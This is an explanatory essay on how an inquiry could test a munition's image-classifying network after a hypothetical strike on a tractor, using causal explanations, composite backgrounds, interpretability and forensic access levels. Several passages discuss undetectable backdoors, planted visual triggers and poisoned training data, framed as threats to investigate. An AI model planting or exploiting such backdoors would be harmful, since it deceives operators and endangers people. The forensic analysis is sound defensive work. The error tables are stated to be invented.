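Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of the network can detect. A clean result from a TrojAI detector therefore cannot guarantee that the munition's network has none. The theorem does not make a backdoor in this network likely, and many backdoors are easier to find, as the competition showed. Treating the theorem as evidence against the supplier would also be unfair, because the supplier could never disprove the accusation by testing.

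The theorem limits only what someone can learn by examining the network, so other evidence may still help. A trainer who plants a backdoor for an enemy has to tell the enemy how to use it, and their dealings may leave messages, payment records or a witness. Soldiers who place a trigger in a field need orders, which may also leave evidence. Contracts can identify the companies that trained the network and their subcontractors. Supply records can show which version went into the munition, and access logs can show who was able to change it.

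Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss protections that do not depend on finding a backdoor. A customer could require the supplier to prove that it carried out an agreed training procedure correctly, including the random choices. This would require considerably more resources from the supplier than ordinary training, and is much harder to arrange when the customer also relies on the supplier to design the procedure. An army could hardly be negligent for failing to demand such a proof today, but it could reasonably ask for a signed record of who trained the network, with what data and on whose computers.

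How much an investigator can examine depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels of access. Someone with the weights and training data can look for poisoning and backdoors directly. Someone with only the logs and settings from the system's use can reconstruct what happened around the model. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the system's behaviour, with much less confidence.

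After the tractor strike, the developer would have the best access, but it also employs or hired the people who had the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. An inquiry should therefore secure the weights, training data and access logs before asking the developer what it thinks went wrong. If the developer cannot say who trained the network or who could alter it, the inquiry may never learn whether there was a backdoor, but it could still find the developer at fault for not keeping those records.

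## Testing the network directly

If the inquiry obtains the network's weights and the last frame, it can test the network directly instead of relying on anyone's explanation of the 0.91 score. In an intervention test, an engineer changes one thing in the input or the model, reruns the network and records whether the output changes. An engineer who suspects the drawbar, for example, can remove it from the frame and see whether the score still reaches 0.85. The other side can repeat the test and should get the same number, though somebody still has to decide what to change and what to replace it with.

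### But-for causes and actual causes

Courts commonly ask whether harm would have happened but for someone's conduct. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the same idea to a network. It treats each pixel as a variable that could have had another value, and the output as a variable that depends on all the pixels. A feature is a but-for cause of the output if a different value for that feature would have changed the output.

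Blacking out either the object or the background lowered the tractor frame's score below the threshold, so each was a but-for cause of the dive, at least when the removed region is replaced with black.

The but-for test breaks down when one cause can stand in for another. Suppose the tractor has an upright exhaust pipe as well as a drawbar, and the score stays at 0.88 if the engineer removes either one but falls to 0.40 without both. Neither is a but-for cause by itself, and an engineer who removed one thing at a time would wrongly clear them both. Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which Chockler and Halpern use, deals with this. A set of features X was an actual cause of an outcome if

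1. X really had the values in question, and the outcome really occurred;
2. with some other values for X, and possibly with certain other facts held as they actually were, the outcome would not have occurred;
3. no smaller part of X meets condition 2.

The pipe and the drawbar together meet all three conditions.

In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. Similarly, if a second munition had been circling the farm and would have hit the tractor two minutes later, the first munition's dive would still be an actual cause of the driver's death.

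Chockler and Halpern complain that no current explanation method deals with causal connections between pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that images have no such connections, since covering one pixel does not change its neighbours. That is true of the image file, but in the field a trailer without a drawbar would not cast a drawbar's shadow. An engineer who wants to know whether the munition would have spared such a trailer has to remove both the drawbar and its shadow from the image.

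### Which pixels are enough

A cause in this sense is something the output needed. One can also ask which part of the frame would have been enough by itself to produce that output. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) adapted a debugging technique that ranks lines of code by how often they run in failed tests. They ranked pixels instead, using 2,000 partly covered copies of each picture, then added pixels back in that order until the network returned its original label.

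ReX, a later tool by Chockler and colleagues, searches more systematically and needs only the network's outputs. It divides the picture at random into four parts, runs the network on the possible combinations, and subdivides the parts that matter. It repeats this from about 20 starting divisions and averages the results. The final set of pixels averaged between 3 and 5 per cent of the picture. It may not be the smallest possible set, because finding that is computationally intractable.

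Analysts can easily overrate a sufficient set of pixels. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a patch of a ladybird photograph that a network labels "ladybird". Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. In another example, a few pixels were enough for the label "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04 instead of the original 0.6. A munition with an engagement threshold of 0.85 would not have dived at 0.04. Kelly and Chockler's method lets the analyst require a minimum confidence, and an inquiry should set it at the engagement threshold.

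The sets also differ between networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on the same pictures, and one of them recognised a seashell from a completely different region than the others did. An explanation of a similar network is therefore a poor substitute for testing the one that was on board. In all 15 networks, misclassified pictures needed larger sets on average than correctly classified ones (12.2 per cent of the picture against 7.5 in one case), but a difference in averages would not diagnose an individual error.

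### Asking about one thing at a time

An intervention test starts with a definite question, so the reliability of its answer can be calculated, whereas attributions divide up a score without a specific question to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular attributions can do no better than guessing about local behaviour, and they also proved a guarantee for running the network many times.

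Suppose the question is whether the drawbar's brightness affects the gun score at all. The engineer sets the brightness to n random values within a range of width δ and runs the network on each. If the network ignores the drawbar, the score never moves, so there can be no false alarm. If the score does move by at least ε somewhere in the range, and cannot change faster than L per unit of brightness, then the stretch where it moves cannot be very narrow, and

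chance of detecting it = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

If ε = 0.06 (the fall from 0.91 to 0.85), L = 6 and δ = 1, the fraction is 0.02, and 150 runs give a 95 per cent chance of detection. The method needs no baseline, so there is no dispute over which one to use. Its weak point is L, the limit on how abruptly the score can change, which somebody has to justify. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the method is better suited to inquiries that start with a specific suspicion.

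### The tractor on a thousand backgrounds

Suppose the army was cleared to use the munition over grass and paved surfaces, and the strike took place on ploughed land. An engineer cuts the tractor and trailer out of the strike frame and pastes them onto 500 photographs of approved ground and 500 of other ground, drawn at random from two large collections. The engineer then runs the network on each image and counts a gun score of 0.85 or higher as an error. The results are invented.

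| Background | Images | Errors | Error rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 30 | 6 per cent | 4.2 to 8.4 |
| Not approved | 500 | 290 | 58 per cent | 53.6 to 62.2 |

The intervals allow for luck in drawing the photographs. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the error rate, n the number of images and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

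The gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Over approved ground, the network would not have targeted this same tractor about 94 times in 100. That is good evidence that flying over ploughed land caused the strike, which is one element of a case against the army. It does not establish whether the crew knew where the boundary was, whether the commander had a reason to cross it, or whether the developer should have programmed the munition to prevent the strike.

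The 6 per cent may also trouble the developer. If the developer promised in the data sheet that the network would make errors on 2 per cent of tractors, the whole interval lies above that figure. But the 2 per cent was an average over many tractors, and the 500 images all show the same one, which might look unusually like a gun. To test the promise, the engineer would have to repeat the test with a few hundred different tractors.

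The picture could change again if the engineer sorts the same thousand images by whether the ground shows churned mud:

| Background | With mud: errors | Without mud: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 24 of 40 (60 per cent) | 6 of 460 (1.3 per cent) |
| Not approved | 280 of 400 (70 per cent) | 10 of 100 (10 per cent) |

In this case, the mud matters much more than the approved boundary. Grassland has muddy gateways, so the developer had cleared the network for places where it mistook this tractor for a gun more often than not. The army's flight made the mistake more likely mainly because ploughed land has more mud. This would support a claim of negligent testing or defective design, and the developer and the army might well share the fault.

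The mud was already in the engineer's photographs, though, and muddy photographs may also be darker or show more wheel ruts. A better test would add mud to a random half of the clean backgrounds and compare the two halves. For a design claim, the family would also need an alternative design, which could be tested on the same images. If a version of the network retrained on guns and tractors in equal amounts of mud makes far fewer errors on those images and still recognises guns, the family has the comparison that the risk-utility test requires.

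None of these results would rule out deception, because any alteration an enemy made to the tractor would appear in all 1,000 images. The engineer can check for this by pasting an ordinary tractor of the same model into the same backgrounds. If the ordinary tractor produces errors on 55 per cent of the unapproved backgrounds, any alteration to the original hardly mattered. If it produces errors on 5 per cent, someone should examine how the tractor that the munition hit differs from it.

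### Removing a suspected marking

Suppose there is a difference, an orange square on the side of the trailer. The engineer paints over the square in the strike frame to match the metal around it, and the score falls from 0.91 to 0.52. Painting over any part of the frame might change the score, so the engineer does the same to 99 control patches of equal size elsewhere on the tractor and trailer. The scores range from 0.80 to 0.93, and only four are below 0.85.

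The square had the largest effect of the 100 patches. If it were no different from the rest, the chance of that would be 1 in 100. The comparison is fair only if the controls are similar in kind. Covering a conspicuous object like the orange square may change the score more than covering plain metal, so the controls should include reflectors, number plates and lamps.

Next, the engineer adds the square to 200 photographs of other tractors that the network had classified correctly. If the network now classifies 190 of them as guns, the square alone is enough to cause the error on almost any tractor, as a planted trigger would be. If it misclassifies only 12, the square probably mattered in this frame only in combination with the drawbar, the mud or the light.

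Even a result of 190 out of 200 would not show who was at fault. A saboteur might have poisoned the training pictures, or unaltered training pictures might have shown guns with orange recognition panels. The farmer might have bought the trailer with a hazard sign already on it. If the square had no effect, the network could still contain a backdoor with another trigger, since some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

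### Test images that could not be photographs

All these tests assume that the network responds to an altered picture much as it would to a real scene, but often it doesn't. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant regions of medical scans pushed a network towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassified partly masked pictures. Vision transformers, which process a picture as separate patches, classified the same pictures correctly when the covered patches were dropped from the input. A convolutional network cannot skip a covered region, so the engineer has to fill it with something. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually all the altered images ReX generates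 are unlike the training data, though they take it as a good sign that networks still classify them sensibly.

Testers can avoid blank rectangles by filling the removed area with real scenery. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) replaced everything outside the object with a randomly chosen photograph in 1,208 test pictures, to check whether grey fill had distorted its results. For smaller changes, such as removing a drawbar, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours filling the gap with plausible material from a generative model. But both methods leave traces in the image. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) warns that a forgery detector can appear accurate when it is only reacting to traces of processing, and the munition's network might react to them too.

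The engineer can measure this by pasting the tractor back onto its own field with the same software. If the score stays near 0.91, the editing did little harm. Both sets of 500 images went through the same editing, so editing alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points. The engineer should also check the outline of the cut-out, because a strip of the original mud left around the wheels would appear with the tractor on every new background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests its results by shrinking, enlarging and shifting its masks, among other deliberate damage, and an engineer could do the same here.

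Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved objects onto new natural backgrounds and ran five object detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, while false detections fell by 33 to 61 per cent. The detectors mostly failed by producing no usable box. The effect persisted when the blending method changed, and a weaker version appeared in unedited photographs, so the editing was not the whole cause.

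The 58 per cent in the tractor example would therefore be an unusual result, and the engineer should report missed detections separately. If the network had drawn no box around the tractor in 100 of the 500 unapproved images, it would have labelled the tractor a gun in 290 of the remaining 400, or 72.5 per cent. The 58 per cent is the better estimate of the danger to a tractor, because the munition cannot dive at something it has not detected. The 72.5 per cent estimates how often the label is wrong once the network has drawn a box.

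For the most convincing check, the army could park the same model of tractor and trailer in a muddy field in low sun, fly the camera over it without a warhead, and use the unedited images. Forty flights would give much wider intervals than 500 composites, but if the two methods roughly agreed, the objection about unrealistic images would be much weaker.

### What each party can test

The developer, the army and the family would not all be able to run these tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their three levels of access with an invented case of an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm uses its logs to reconstruct what happened around the model, with medium confidence. An outside regulator reaches a conclusion with low confidence, partly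 because the model has changed since the incident.

Their scheme carries over to the tractor roughly as follows:

| Access | Possible tests | Grade in the financial case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Replay, changes inside the network, retraining with trailers | High | What people knew and intended |
| Logs and settings | Reconstruction of the flight and the threshold; replay if the army has a copy that runs | Medium | How training produced the weakness |
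| Inputs and outputs only | Replay, if someone lets the family's expert submit images | Low | Whether this is the version that flew; whether the cause was poisoning or honest training |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has evaluated on a body of real investigations, so an expert who calls a finding "high confidence" under this scheme is not giving the court an error rate. They also caution that internal methods, such as tracing an output to training pictures, can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it.

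The low grade for intervention tests seems too pessimistic. An expert who can only submit images would get the same 30 and 290 errors as the developer, provided both are testing the same network. The main difficulty is establishing that they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model version attestation, a timestamped record that others can verify, tying a particular output to the version and settings that produced it. For the munition, this would mean recording a fingerprint of the weights together with the threshold, the camera settings and the software that prepared the frame. Without such a record, the developer could supply an updated network that makes 20 errors instead of 290, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

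They also advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. With a chatbot, that includes the activations in the computer's memory. The munition's memory burned with the tractor, but an engineer with the weights and the exact frame can recompute the activations. The frame cannot be replaced. Their list of possible causes also includes a system that nobody attacked and that worked as built but still produced harmful output. Investigators who start by looking for an attacker can easily overlook this possibility.

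### Looking inside the network

Experts who have the weights can also intervene on the network itself, for example by switching off a group of units and running the frame again. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use tests like this to try to work out what computation a network performs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the aim is to explain how a model transforms and combines information across its layers, as well as what information it represents. Researchers look for circuits, which are connected parts of the network that together produce some behaviour. For the tractor, an expert might report a circuit in which units that respond to long thin metal and units that respond to churned earth together raise the gun score.

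A circuit would be much closer to a reason than a heatmap is, but another expert might find a different circuit that works just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits inside it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read consistently as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 accounts of the same small network.

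They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks generally allowed more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

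Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and they acknowledge that the problem might shrink in large networks trained on complicated data, although they think anyone who believes this should show why. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not have to be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it.

For an inquiry, the pragmatic reply is mostly right. Suppose the developer's expert describes a circuit for "barrel-like object" and the family's expert describes one for "metal on mud". If both circuits predict that the score would fall below 0.85 on grass, the court can accept that prediction without choosing between them. If they predict different scores, the engineer can run the tractor on grass and measure the score. In either case, the intervention test provides the proof, and the circuit helps by suggesting which test to run.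 The lack of a unique explanation matters more if a party wants to prove something that no test image could settle, such as that the network "really" represented the drawbar as a barrel.

A more modest use of a network's internal activations is to predict its errors. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a small monitor to spot errors from the activations of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Given one error and one correct classification, the monitors from two of the three training runs ranked the error as more suspicious 90.9 and 96.2 per cent of the time. The third managed 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The three runs averaged 79 per cent, compared with 55.7 for the best method based on the network's outputs, but the failed run shows that a munition's monitor would need to be tested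 before delivery. A good monitor would be of little use to the inquiry, but it might have prevented the dive. If such monitors become reliable, leaving one out could become a design question.

### Models that people can read from the start

A developer could instead build a network with readable intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first scores concepts that people have named, such as "barrel", "tracks" and "trailer", and then computes the class from those scores alone. The developer could then have required both "barrel" and "tracks" to score above 0.8 before the munition could dive. If the tractor had scored 0.9 for "barrel" but 0.2 for "tracks", the rule would have prevented the dive. Had the "tracks" score been 0.85 instead, anyone reading the log could have seen at once that the network had mistaken the trailer's wheels for tracks.

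The log would not show why. The step from pixels to "tracks" is still a trained network, and mud might raise the score for "tracks" just as it raised the score for "gun". Built-in explanations need testing like any others. *AIM* (2025) presents a model that learns masks showing which parts of a picture it uses. Because the masks might simply favour the centre, the paper also tests the model on bird photographs cropped off-centre. Intervention tests need some care with these models too. Chockler and colleagues assume that inputs are independent, but warn that this may not hold for concept bottleneck models and that the results could then be inaccurate.

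The developer has to make this choice before deployment, because a readable model trained after the strike would only be a surrogate for the network used in it. The family could still argue that the developer should have chosen a readable model. They would have to show that one with comparable accuracy was available at the time, and that using it would have made a difference. A readable model that struck fewer tractors would meet the second requirement, and so might one whose concept scores would have led a tester to notice the confusion about wheels. But if the readable model would have made the same mistake, and nobody would have looked at its scores until after the strike, the driver would still have died, and the model's only benefit to the family would have been a better log.
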